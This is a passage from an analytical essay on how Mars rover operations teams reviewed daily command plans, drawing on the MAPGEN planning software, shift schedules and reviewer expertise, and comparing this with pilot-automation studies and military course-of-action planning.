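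The battery is 42 watt-hours short. A planner in the first month might have the rover nap, as the Opportunity team did in 2013, but the plan has only ten minutes to spare, which would add ten watt-hours at most. The planner could instead cut the drive to 12 minutes, or replace the arm work with an hour of charging. Both changes would satisfy the rules, so choosing between them takes someone who knows why the scientists wanted the rock touched and what they hope to find at the end of the drive.

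### Simulating the commands

APGEN simulated only the plan, so JPL used other methods to check the commands. Before sending the sequence for a critical event, a team ran it on a testbed, both as intended and with things going wrong. The team then reviewed the sequence and took outsiders through the commands and test results.

Testing every routine command this way would have taken a lot of work, so teams reused sequences they had already validated. JPL required a test for any non-standard part of a sequence, meaning any part with even one command that did not normally belong there. Under this rule, nobody has to judge whether a change is important enough to test, as they would have to under the extra review that NASA's board proposed after the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. The rule also directs testing towards unfamiliar work, where command errors were more common.

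*Command Errors*, an undated guide to checking spacecraft commands, sorts the possible checks by difficulty. The easy checks test whether a command exists, whether it has the right number of inputs, and whether each input is of the right type and within the allowed range. They take little enough effort to run on every file, but they can miss serious mistakes. The correction that eventually led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor went to the wrong memory addresses, and a range check accepts a wrong address if it is valid.

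Many flight rules have the form "don't send command X in condition Y". Software can always find X, but determining Y ranges from straightforward to impossible. The guide therefore recommends a third result besides pass and fail, for when the command is present but the check could not establish the condition. Someone can then follow it up. With only two results, the software would have to block the command or pass it without knowing whether it was safe.

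According to the same guide, no fixed list of checks can confirm that the commands do what their author wanted. The author has to run them somewhere harmless and look at what happens. If the simulated rover turns left and stops safely but the rock was on the right, the simulation helps only if someone notices the mistake.

### What the model left out

Bresina and colleagues did not think it feasible to encode everything that made one legal plan better than another. The scientists cared about when observations happened and which ones could be cut with the least loss when there wasn't enough power for all of them. The engineers preferred certain patterns of power use and plans that would be easy to turn into commands.

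MAPGEN had almost no way to express such preferences. A scientist could ask for three pictures of the sky taken 30 minutes to six hours apart, but not specify that wider spacing would be better. They could restrict a spectrometer reading to between 10:00 and 15:00, but not ask for it to be as near noon as possible. The planner could imitate a preference by repeatedly tightening a limit and checking whether the plan still worked, but this took too long to be practical.

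The developers began adding preferences to the software after seeing it in use, and they considered four methods of combining them. The utilitarian method adds up how well a plan meets each preference, and the weakest-link method compares plans by the preference each meets worst. If plan A scores 9 and 3 on two scientists' preferences and plan B scores 5 and 5, the utilitarian method picks A and the weakest-link method picks B. Someone still has to decide which method is fairer, so encoding the preferences does not settle the disagreement between the two scientists.

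The software also gave poor explanations. When an activity would not fit, MAPGEN could produce a minimal set of constraints that could not all hold, called a nogood. Planners found nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor, which dealt only with whole activities. But while they were building a plan, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used these, to debug the program.

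The sets grew so large because of how MAPGEN added activities. It had already chosen orders for the activities in the plan, including the small ones inside larger ones, without considering the new activity. The new activity's constraints often conflicted with these earlier choices. If the length of a large activity contributed to the conflict, the nogood included all the smaller activities that determined its length.

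To shorten the explanations, Bresina and colleagues first replaced the contents of a large activity with its duration wherever only the duration mattered, then merged chains of durations and daily constraints into single items. On examples from the mission, this cut a nogood to about a tenth of its size, so an explanation with 300 constraints would still have 30. Some of the remaining constraints came from the order the software itself had chosen, and the developers thought a further step might merge these too. Because a summary could itself be confusing, they suggested letting users expand any part of it.

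At the approval meeting, a scientist whose observation was missing might reasonably ask what would have to be removed to make room for it. Planners wanted MAPGEN to answer such questions, but it couldn't. MAPGEN also stopped searching for a place for an activity once this had taken more effort than the activity's priority allowed, so an observation could be missing even when there was room for it. This limit let MAPGEN respond quickly, but its failure to place an activity did not prove that no legal plan could include it. Passing the checks was much better evidence that a plan was legal than that it was the best one available.

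Terrain was a more dangerous omission. Hayden and Tumer's table for the rovers, which draws partly on a JPL project to develop software for later rovers, lists the conditions for starting a drive over difficult ground: the motors and sensors must be working, it must be daytime, and the terrain must be safe. Software can check the first two from the rover's data and the clock. But the table's signs of unsafe terrain include stalled motors, slipping wheels and less progress than expected, all of which appear after the drive has begun.

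Spirit ran into this problem in the spring of 2009, when it was driving beside a low plateau called Home Plate and its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand hidden underneath. One of its six wheels had stopped working three years earlier. Engineers practised for months with a test rover on Earth before they tried to drive Spirit out, and in January 2010 NASA announced that it would stay where it was. The rover was short of power because it could not move to a slope that would tilt its solar panels towards the low winter Sun, and NASA last heard from it that March.

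A plan for a drive like this could satisfy every rule about timing, heat and power, but the model does not track the strength of the ground under the crust. Human reviewers could not see under the crust either, though they could worry about what the pictures did not show and ask for a shorter drive or a different route. A reviewer who asked for that every day would have greatly reduced how much the mission explored. The accident is better evidence that the model was incomplete than that human reviewers would have caught the problem.

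### How much of the review did software do?

Software made nearly all of the comparisons needed to check a plan. A plan with 50 activities contains 1,225 pairs that might overlap when they shouldn't, and that doesn't include checks on the battery. To compare every pair during a 15-minute approval meeting, like the one in August 2011, people would have had to check more than one pair a second. They had to be able to assume that someone or something had already made these comparisons.

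Ai-Chang and colleagues also claim that MAPGEN let engineers build more complex plans, which achieved more science, in less time than they could have otherwise. But they developed the program themselves, and they offer no comparison with a team that worked without it. Earlier missions had managed with software that only flagged violations, at least when the plans were simpler or there was more time, but it is much harder to see how the rover team could have managed without the flagging.

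There is also good evidence that a plan had to do more than obey the rules, so checking for that was probably not the main purpose of review. MAPGEN could build a whole day's plan that obeyed the rules and included nearly as many observations as possible, but planners rarely let it. These plans were hard to explain and often did badly on preferences that nobody had encoded.

Some warnings added to the reviewers' work. Where a mistake could destroy a spacecraft, teams tended to prefer checks that raised too many alarms over checks that missed something, and people then had to sort through the false ones. *Command Errors* gives an example from Curiosity. Before a change to the rover's software, operators saw false warnings that their commands were meant for the wrong version. The same warnings were correct after the change, so an operator who had learned to dismiss them could have dismissed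 a real error.

This evidence better supports the view that software freed people to judge what it didn't check than the view that it did most of the reviewing, though people could not have done their part without it. Machine checking is a good explanation of why the review was practical, but it doesn't explain how reviewers caught faults that no rule described.

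## Did review depend on having plenty of time?

The Mars rover teams had hours to consider each plan, largely because the signal delay ruled out steering by hand. They sent instructions in batches at times they knew in advance, and reviewers could check each batch before it was sent.

Earlier deep-space missions allowed much more time. Mishkin, Lee and colleagues, in *Integrated Human-Robotic Missions to the Moon and Mars*, describe single loads of tens of thousands of commands that could control a spacecraft for months and take weeks or more to prepare. One bad sequence could end the mission by pointing the spacecraft the wrong way or switching off a key device. The long preparation did little harm because an orbiter or a probe in empty space rarely meets surprises, so a plan would probably still suit it a month later.

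A rover's plan could go out of date overnight. If review needed weeks, it should have broken down on the Mars Exploration Rovers.

### From weeks to 18 hours

*From Prime to Extended Mission* (Michkin and Laubach, 2006) puts the rovers' early turnaround at about 18 hours, and Bass and colleagues put it at 19. Bresina and colleagues report that the ground team nominally had 19.5 hours, because it wanted to wait for the latest data and still had to finish before the rover's morning.

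The team kept its approval gates under this schedule, and both rovers far outlasted their planned 90 sols. However, nobody measured whether reviewers caught as many faults as they would have with three weeks.

Part of the saving came from moving work out of the daily process. NASA Tech Briefs describes a split between tactical tasks, which had to follow the Martian clock, and strategic tasks, which people could do more slowly. Long-term science planning and negotiations over communications were strategic, so the people working quickly to command the rover each night did not also have to do them.

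Reusable work helped more as the mission went on. Barrett and colleagues report that planning one sol's activities initially took up to four hours. Later, a planner prepared a rough "skeleton" of the sol in a spreadsheet the day before, often in less than 15 minutes. Using the skeleton, the team could often plan the activities for up to three sols in under 45 minutes. The method depended on knowing which patterns recurred, which took months of experience, so it cannot be how the team managed in the first weeks.

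In those weeks the mission relied on a large staff. Three overlapping shifts could work longer than any one person, but information could be lost at each change of shift. Parke and Mishkin cite an air traffic control study in which a quarter of all operational errors came in the first 15 minutes after one controller briefed another and handed over.

The rover mission scheduled its first shift to brief the second before the main science meeting. Most of both shifts then attended the meeting, so the incoming staff heard the information twice and also heard the scientists argue about it. Parke and Mishkin recommend that people handing over explain problems and intentions, because a list of what happened gives the next person a poorer picture of the situation. The original staffing plan had no overlap between the last shift of one day and the first of the next. Managers judged this unacceptable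 and arranged for key staff from those shifts to meet face to face too.

### Living on Mars time

The schedule also depended on people working while the rover slept. The mission's pre-landing study compared Mars time with ordinary Earth shifts on a 1,000-point scale, with 400 points for achieving the full mission return and 100 for morale. Mars time scored better on commanding the rover every sol and on leaving time for problems, but worse on sustainability. In the study's judgment, people could keep it up without a break for less than 30 sols.

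The mission used it for about 90, with blocks of days off. One team worked four days and then had three off, while another alternated seven days on and seven off. Bass and colleagues found that people who had moved to Pasadena for the mission generally coped better than locals, who still had families to look after and Earth-time meetings to attend. Some local staff came in on their days off to do other work. One operator rented a flat near JPL and went home to his family only on his days off.

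One scientist cheerfully told SpaceNews that most of the rover team were averaging four or five hours of sleep a night. If his impression was even roughly right, the mission gained review time but its reviewers were tired. Bass and colleagues warn that mental fatigue impairs judgement, but they also think Mars time reduced the risk to the rovers by giving the team longer to prepare commands. There is no count of errors by shift to show which effect was larger. It was difficult to refuse the schedule because people treated working it as a badge of honour.

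Michkin and Laubach say the team never intended to keep up this pace indefinitely. The mission moved to Earth time after its first 90 sols, and by 2009 each shift had a ten-hour deadline. This slowed exploration. The team allowed a rover to drive and move its arm only once per shift, even when the shift's plan covered three sols.

### Shorter shifts on later rovers

Curiosity's team also started with long days. NASA JPL planned for 12 to 16 hours over two shifts during roughly the first 90 days, and wanted to cut that to eight or less. In a November 2012 announcement that Design World reprinted, after three months on Mars time, the project manager said the process had gone from more than 16 hours to 12.

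About two months later, the daily process was down to 11 hours. *Sol 153 Update on Curiosity from USGS Scientist Ken Herkenhoff* mentions that part of the science team spent a couple of hours each afternoon getting a head start on the next sol. Some of the work had therefore moved out of the daily process, but it still took up the team's time.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Curiosity team could do the job in seven hours by 2020. It gives a starting timeline of 16 hours for both Curiosity and the earlier rovers, which fits Curiosity but is shorter than the other accounts give for Spirit and Opportunity.

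The 2018 mission plan for Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, set a starting target of five hours. Hazelrig and colleagues joke that even five hours had "negative margin". Four months before landing, the team needed at least two hours to bundle a command load, and it had to repeat this step for every new version.

Software had not taken over most of the checking either. By landing, the team had automated about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules, a much smaller share than the published examples of Spirit and Opportunity's rules suggested. Hazelrig and colleagues describe the rest of the process as "heavily manual". The automated rules may still account for much of the checking if they cover the most frequent comparisons, but people evidently had many rules left to check.

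Perseverance's planners saved time by building plans from reusable components and looking three to five sols ahead. In *COCPIT*, Deliz, Connell and colleagues describe planning software that let everyone edit and review the same plan at once while the software kept checking the constraints. The team put activities that nobody had yet tried on Mars through a separate, longer process to decide whether they needed extra validation. This kept some of the slower review for unfamiliar work, where command errors had been more common.

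### Four meanings of "slow"

This work could be called slow because reviewers had many hours for each plan, because each reviewer had few plans, because everyone knew the deadline, or because little went wrong if nobody approved a plan in time. All four were true of the rovers to some degree, but each helps a reviewer in a different way.

More hours per plan do not always mean more review time per activity. Suppose every team spends a tenth of its preparation time on review, and each rover plan contains 50 activities. Suppose also that an older deep-space load takes 120 working hours to prepare and contains 500 activities of 40 commands each, or 20,000 commands. Only the rover preparation times below come from the missions.

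| Plan | Preparation (hours) | Review (minutes) | Activities | Review minutes per activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-space load | 120 | 720 | 500 | 1.4 |
| Spirit, early 2004 | 18 | 108 | 50 | 2.2 |
| Curiosity, by 2020 | 7 | 42 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Perseverance, target | 5 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |

On these assumptions, the team with three working weeks has less time to review each activity than the team with 18 hours. That order depends heavily on the assumed 40 commands per activity. If an activity took 100 commands, the deep-space load would contain 200 activities and reviewers would have 3.6 minutes for each. The drop from Spirit to Perseverance is more certain, unless later teams spent a larger share of the shift on review or put fewer activities in each plan.

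Reusing activities can make up much of the difference. If 40 of Perseverance's 50 activities were familiar and took 15 seconds each to check, reviewers would have 20 minutes left for the other ten, or two minutes each. That is close to Spirit's figure in the table, but it only works if the familiar activities have not changed, as SOHO's procedure had.

Dividing the plan among reviewers helps even more. One person reviewing all 50 activities in 30 minutes would have 36 seconds for each, while ten specialists who took five activities apiece would have six minutes for each. However, this means paying more people. Early in Spirit's mission, about 66 people attended the two-hour science meeting, which used about 132 hours of staff time on a single sol.

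Those people also had few plans to review. Someone working four shifts a week on one rover would have seen about four daily plans, then had three days off. At four plans an hour, the same person would have had no time to study the pictures of the ground, even if the rover had been just as far away and the flight rules just as clear.

Knowing the deadline mainly helped managers. Barrett and colleagues explain that the team knew the possible communication windows months ahead, so managers could fill the six engineering positions on each shift in advance. But a known deadline could encourage people to wait. While working on Mars time, the team often delayed decisions in the hope of newer data, then had less time to finish than the process called for. After returning to Earth time, the team had to plan with the data it already had, which Bass and colleagues thought more realistic.

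### What happened without a new plan

A Martian day, or sol, is longer than an Earth day, so a rover's evening data sometimes arrived too late in the day on Earth for the team to plan the next sol. During these "restricted sols", as JPL calls them, the team let the rover do only things that would not interfere with the next decision, such as measuring the atmosphere, and kept it from driving away from rocks that the scientists still wanted to study.

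*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) reports how much this reduced Curiosity's productivity in three campaigns. At a site called Pahrump Hills, seven of the nine planning shifts fell in a restricted period. On five of the campaign's 19 sols, the rover made little progress towards its goals because it had just driven and the team had not yet seen where it was. It had enough spare energy and waking time for about 72 more hours of useful work.

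The team sometimes ran out of time even when it had the data. It might then drop or postpone an activity, or leave a sol nearly empty, which it called a runout sol. This meant it could shorten the plan instead of skipping the review. Gaines and colleagues were studying productivity, so they did not check whether reviewers missed more faults on busy days, but the losses they describe were in science, with no harm to the rover.

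A rover can usually wait for commands because it is stable when parked. It isn't falling or drifting off course, and it can sleep through much of the sol while its battery recharges. Engineers can also program a spacecraft to respond to a long silence. Mishkin and colleagues describe a timer that runs while no commands arrive. When the timer expires, the spacecraft may turn its antenna towards Earth to improve the chance of contact, and a solar-powered one turns its panels towards the Sun so that it does not run out of energy.

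Safe mode applies the same idea to faults. The spacecraft abandons its planned activities, protects its power and temperature, and waits for people to work out what went wrong. Safe mode does not repair the fault, and it depends on stored settings that people must get right beforehand. On Mars Global Surveyor, one of those settings was corrupted, and the protective response helped to destroy the spacecraft. Reviewers therefore need to examine what a spacecraft will do while it waits, as they would any other plan, before anyone relies on it.

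Waiting a day can also be safe even when waiting a whole season is dangerous, as was the case for the Spirit rover once it was stuck in sand with winter coming.

### When a spacecraft could not wait

During a landing, the delay rules out approval. Perseverance opened its parachute about 240 seconds after entering the atmosphere, according to Space Odyssey Hub. Even with Mars at its closest, news of the entry would take about three minutes to reach Earth and a reply would take just as long, so an instant approval would arrive about two minutes after the parachute had to open. The spacecraft therefore had to land by itself, using instructions that people had reviewed before it arrived.

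People took back control of Spirit and Opportunity as soon as the rovers could safely wait for instructions. Malin Space Science Systems' *Getting Data from the Mars Exploration Rovers* explains that each lander first deflated its airbags, righted itself and opened automatically. The team then spread the preparations for driving over several sols because many of them required human decisions.

An orbit insertion has a similar deadline. The spacecraft must fire its engine near its destination to slow down, and if it waits for permission, it flies past. NEAR missed the asteroid Eros after its burn aborted, and did not enter orbit until more than a year later. Teams therefore had to review orbit insertion sequences beforehand, and JPL gave them extra testing.

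Crewed missions also did much of their review before the flight, even though Earth orbit was close enough for controllers to see the result of one command before sending the next. Mishkin and colleagues describe a formal review of a Shuttle flight's schedule, procedures and flight rules three to four months before launch. Controllers could act quickly during the flight partly because they had settled so much beforehand.

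Of the four kinds of slowness, a safe outcome when nobody approves seems to have mattered most. Rover teams cut their hours per plan by more than half and kept the review, partly because they could always give the rover less to do. If an idle rover had been likely to die, the same shortage of time would have pressured reviewers to approve plans they had not checked. Having few plans per reviewer seems to have mattered almost as much. Even when refusing is harmless, a person with hundreds of plans to read will either hold up the work or stop reading carefully.

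A safe default only helps if people are willing to use it. SOHO's team went ahead without resolving the simulator's warning, though it could apparently have waited until it had done so.

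## What did expert reviewers add?

Planners rarely let MAPGEN build a whole day's plan, although Bresina and colleagues rated the results of its "plan all" command near-optimal, measured by the number of observations. One reason was that planners had to explain the plan at the approval meeting.

In early tests, operators found a fully automatic plan too hard to analyse in the time they had, probably partly because some of the software's decisions, such as which of two conflicting activities to put first, were arbitrary. If a geologist asked why the arm work came before the drive, the reason might be only that the program had tried that order and it had worked. But the battery or another scientist's request might also have required that order, and the planner could not easily tell which explanation was right.

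### Building the plan in pieces

MAPGEN had a holding area, called the hopper, for requests that were not yet in the plan. A planner could select a few and ask the program to fit them around the existing activities. For closer control, the planner could pick one activity and a rough time, and the program would look for a legal plan that put the activity as close to that time as possible.

According to Bresina and colleagues, repeating the first of these operations led to a result similar to "plan all". Planners probably gave up little science by working piece by piece, though the developers give no count of the observations lost. By the end, a planner had watched each request go in and knew which ones had fitted easily, which had delayed the drive and which had not fitted. People were likely to ask about these things at the approval meeting. The planner also had a complete plan ready at almost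 any moment, which helped if a shift ran late.

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that the team was still using the program after more than two years, and that lessons from it influenced the design of the planning system for Curiosity.

This is good evidence of what planners wanted, but weak evidence that their way of working was safer. The developers watched people use the program, but did not test how many planted faults the planners found in each kind of plan. People may simply prefer plans they have worked on, and someone who has spent hours on a plan may be slow to see what is wrong with it.

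### Could the people who made the plan also review it?

The Tactical Activity Planner was the plan's main author, so their sign-off was not an independent check. Most of the others at the approval meeting, including the scientists and the rover planners, had also contributed to the plan, so an auditor would not accept the approval as independent review.

But they had worked on different parts of the plan and wanted different things from it. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, describe geologists and atmospheric scientists negotiating with colleagues who were looking for traces of ancient life. The instrument engineers wanted to collect data efficiently, while the vehicle engineers had to keep the rover safe. A scientist whose observation had been left out had good reason to ask whether the cut was necessary, and an engineer responsible for the battery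 had little to gain from another picture.

Having reviewers with different knowledge matters more than having many reviewers. If one reviewer misses 20 of 100 faulty plans, and a second also misses 20 percent but makes unrelated mistakes, only four faulty plans get past both.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 faults depend on a mistaken belief that both reviewers hold, such as that a patch of ground is firm. Both will miss all ten. Each also misses ten of the other 90 through ordinary lapses, and both will miss about one of those, so 11 faulty plans get through. A third reviewer with the same belief would reduce this to about ten, and a fourth would hardly help. A reviewer with reason to doubt that the ground is firm could help more than either.

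An outside reviewer might not share the mistaken belief but, like the JAXA staff responsible for Hitomi, might know too little to notice a fault. The rover team chose reviewers who understood the plan, even though they were less independent. In the early months, the team regained some independence by handing the plan to a new shift before transmission.

Chan and colleagues' interviews also suggest how such a team could become too agreeable. Several operators described their job as helping people reach a decision. One anticipated arguments and proposed compromises early, so that "everyone felt like they were getting a little something". Others narrowed the options before presenting them to the group. This must have saved a lot of time, but the rest of the team would not have looked closely at an option that a coordinator had already dropped. People might also have been reluctant to reopen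 a compromise that had taken all morning to reach. The researchers studied negotiation and did not count missed faults, so the interviews cannot show how often this happened.

### What operators had to learn

Chan and colleagues interviewed ten operators for about ten hours in total. All ten had worked on Curiosity, and six had also worked on Perseverance. New operators trained for months and shadowed senior colleagues before joining in.

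Training documents did not teach new planners everything. The new planner on the Opportunity team learned why the arm had to stay down by asking a colleague during the shift. The trainee could already catch typos and spot broken constraints. *My first day roving on Mars* also mentions learning the phonetic alphabet, which the team used so that nobody misheard the identifier of a command sequence. A newcomer could apparently help catch such errors on the first day, but learning to judge the risk of a drive took much longer.

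Operators also had to learn what people in other fields meant. One told Chan and colleagues that the team's scientists and engineers struggled to communicate, and described thinking hard about how to translate the science into a statement of intent that the engineers would understand. Another listened for requests that sounded slightly contradictory and raised them with the rest of the team. JPL created some of these coordinating roles only after months of operations, once the need had become clear.

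The researchers sorted the interview quotations into three groups. The largest, with 40 percent of the quotations, concerned coordination between science and engineering. However, seven of the ten interviewees had coordination roles, so they may have talked about coordination because it was their job. The percentage also does not measure how much coordination contributed to a good plan.

The scientists gradually worked out exactly what they wanted during the day, by comparing possible plans among themselves and with the engineers. By the approval meeting, the reviewers had often heard why an observation mattered and what the scientists would accept in its place. A reviewer who saw only the finished plan could check that it included a picture of a rock, but might not know that the picture would be useless if taken after noon.

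Personal sign-off gave people a reason to gain this understanding, because they had to vouch for what they approved. Nobody compared shifts with and without sign-off, so its effect on errors is unknown. Sign-off does help explain why "plan all" went unused, because a planner who only had to forward the plan could have accepted one that nobody understood.

### When is an expert's intuition reliable?

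A rover planner who judges from a picture that a slope is too risky may be right without being able to say exactly why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had held opposite views of such judgements, tried to work out when to trust them. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options, while Kahneman had studied confident experts who were often wrong.

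Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can see are reliably linked to what happens next. Second, the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those links. They thought that firefighting was fairly regular but long-range political forecasting was not. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, since people can feel equally sure in both settings.

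Much of the rover's daily work met both conditions. A heater draws about the same power each time it warms the same motor at the same outside temperature, and the team worked with the same two vehicles for years. By the next planning day, the rover's data usually showed how far it had driven and how much charge it had left. Someone who worked four shifts a week for a year could have compared about 200 plans with their results.

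Reviewers could learn much less from other parts of the work. Ground that looked firm in pictures could hide soft sand, as Spirit's team discovered, so the pictures did not always reliably show how the wheels would behave. When an activity was attempted for the first time, reviewers had no earlier result to learn from. Mars Global Surveyor's corrupted settings did no visible harm for five months, too long for an operator to connect the result with the original decision without an investigation. Reviewers' intuition should therefore have been most reliable for routine plans and weaker in months with novel work, when JPL's missions had more command errors.

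Reviewers also got feedback mostly on the plans they approved. When the Opportunity team refused to raise the arm while crossing a rock, nobody found out whether the arm would have survived. A reviewer who often refused safe drives would rarely find out that they were safe, while one who approved risky drives would eventually see a rover in trouble. This probably made the teams more careful over time and somewhat reduced how much they explored.

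Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but rover reviewers could also judge a plan by simulating a drive, consulting the rules or asking the person who had built the instrument. Still, the two conditions help explain why years on one vehicle were more useful than general engineering knowledge. They also raise the question of whether experts can review proposals from software whose mistakes they have not had a chance to learn.

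### Pilots who had to give consent

Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades. Under "management by consent", an automated system proposes an action but cannot carry it out until a person agrees. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this arrangement with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, air traffic control's instructions on where and how high to fly.

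Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have noticed. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper on this research, defines two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong for the situation, for example a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out a clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing too little, too much or the wrong thing.

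Pilots often missed the conflicts and so failed to stop the proposed actions. They did worse under time pressure, and particularly badly on implementation conflicts. They were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected. The abstract gives no percentage for how often pilots caught the conflicts, so their catch rate can't be compared with mission operations.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation doing too much. On some aircraft, when a pilot changes the landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits entered for the approach. The designers assumed a new runway would usually mean landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect the limits. Pilots often don't check whether the limits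 are still there, because they asked only for a new runway.

Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This helps them notice when an expected action fails to happen, but gives them no reason to look for an extra one. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a plan should contain a drive and three pictures could confirm all four and miss a fifth activity. SOHO's altered procedure could mislead people in a similar way because it had kept its old name.

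Finding the right information was not always enough to catch an error either. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error. The page was full of numbers that looked alike.

Another simulator study, from 1999, tested software that loaded clearances directly into the aircraft's systems. Pilots using it knew less about the aircraft's current state, and they were less likely to notice when a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene or looked for the wrong problem, such as a faulty autopilot. Typing in a clearance is tedious, but it makes the pilot read the altitude. Planners who built a rover's plan in pieces also had to consider each request, and they began with the latest report on the rover's health.

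Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation supervised by Sarter, reports that pilots' low trust in automated systems was linked to worse detection, as was high trust in air traffic control. Telling reviewers to be sceptical of software may therefore do little unless they also know where to look.

### A poor route from the computer

The pilots in these descents were busy flying, so they might have done better with more time and a clear view of the alternatives. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied a task closer to plan review, asking 30 airline pilots to choose new routes around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and had about 90 minutes of training on the planning software.

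The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software. In the first, pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. The second could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third had all these functions and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. Every pilot worked through the same four flights.

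The trap was on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, where the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms when set to avoid all turbulence and rain. It treated the weather forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged. A western route was better, and the computer would offer it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

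The table shows how many of the ten pilots with each version chose the computer's route on the first and third flights. It also shows how many on the third flight drew up more than one kind of route, such as one east and one west. Pilots who could only sketch did not see the computer's suggestion, but some came up with the same route themselves.

| Software version | First flight: computer's route | Third flight: poor eastern route | Third flight: drew up more than one kind of route |
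|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Route search on request | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 | 4 | 9 |

Four of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion accepted a route that Layton and colleagues considered very poor. With so few pilots, the long-run acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The difference between one pilot and four could also be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time if the versions made no difference. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices.

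The first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, gives stronger evidence that the software affected the pilots' choices. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its route, which passed close to the northern edge of a storm. Only two of the ten who sketched routes chose the same one, while six stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

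Pilots who sketched a route had to choose each point along it. When deciding whether to turn south, they zoomed in on the map and could see that the turn passed close to the forecast storm. Some then began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable, so this was not a safety failure, but it shows how the task changed what pilots thought about.

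On the Texas flight, nine of the ten pilots who received the computer's automatic suggestion drew up more than one kind of route. Several found a western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence near its end. They then chose the eastern route without judging it as strictly. One told the researchers afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

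Pilots examined an alternative but judged it more strictly than the original suggestion, so Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. If the software had recorded only whether pilots examined an alternative, it would have rated these reviews as good.

Making pilots do more of the work could also lead to poor routes. One pilot who only sketched routes chose the poor eastern one without any suggestion from the computer. He built it leg by leg, comparing the next few points on the map each time. Each choice seemed sensible, but he never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. Another pilot sketched a route that went around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the reasonable western one.

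The computer's advantage was clearer on the second flight. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south around a storm, where headwinds added about eight minutes and 3 percent to fuel use. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 with the computer's help, 19 took the faster northern route.

These results only partly support MAPGEN's developers. Building a plan in pieces can raise doubts that a finished plan would not, but it can also lead someone through a series of reasonable steps to a bad plan. The rover's planner had some protection because other people examined the complete plan at the approval meeting. Layton and colleagues suggested that airline flight crews similarly check routes that dispatchers proposed, or the reverse. They also suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm so that people would have to compare them, but they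 worried that users might then overlook a better route that the computer had missed.

### Why experience was not enough

Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. All 30 pilots were professionals, so we can infer little from the comparison about how complete novices would have done. But some pilots with thousands of flying hours still chose the poor route.

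Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why. Pilots had years of feedback on handling aircraft but little practice judging this program's suggestions. They needed to know that it treated forecasts as certain, and they could have learned this by watching its routes go wrong over several months. A rover planner who used MAPGEN every sol had a much better chance to learn what it left out.

Reviewers on the rover missions also had colleagues to question their decisions, while each pilot in the flight-planning study worked alone, with nobody responsible for defending the route and nobody who wanted a different one. In a meeting like the rover teams', a pilot who rejected a western route because of one patch of turbulence would have had to explain that choice to people who could ask why the storms to the east were acceptable. The experiments did not test such a meeting, so its benefit is an inference.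 But they do show that a mission could not have replaced the meeting with any one experienced person and expected the same protection.

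## Did military planning meet the same conditions?

Military staffs meet most of the conditions that the rover team met. Officers with different specialties argue over a plan before a commander accepts it, they work from written rules, and in air operations they follow a fixed cycle. But they do not work in a closed domain. An enemy can move, hide or deceive, and has an incentive to do whatever the plan did not allow for.

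### Choosing a course of action

Under US joint doctrine, a staff works out what its mission requires and then develops several courses of action, which are outline plans of who will do what, where and when. The staff drops any option that would not accomplish the mission, that needs more time or forces than are available, or that would sacrifice too much for what it gains. The remaining options must differ enough to give the commander a real choice.

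The staff then wargames each course of action. Some officers play their own side and others, usually from intelligence, play the enemy. One side moves, the other responds, and the first side responds in turn. The rover team's software could calculate how a drive would affect the battery, but an intelligence officer has to guess what an enemy general would do. Corbett (2026) adds in *AGAMOTTO*, a paper on planning software for the US Army, that current command systems lack built-in simulation for exploring courses of action during live operations.

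Next, the staff scores the options against criteria such as speed and safety. Suppose plan A scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and plan B scores 2 for each. With equal weights, they tie at 4. If speed counts double, A wins 7 to 6, and if safety counts double, B wins 6 to 5. The scoring makes the disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give safety.

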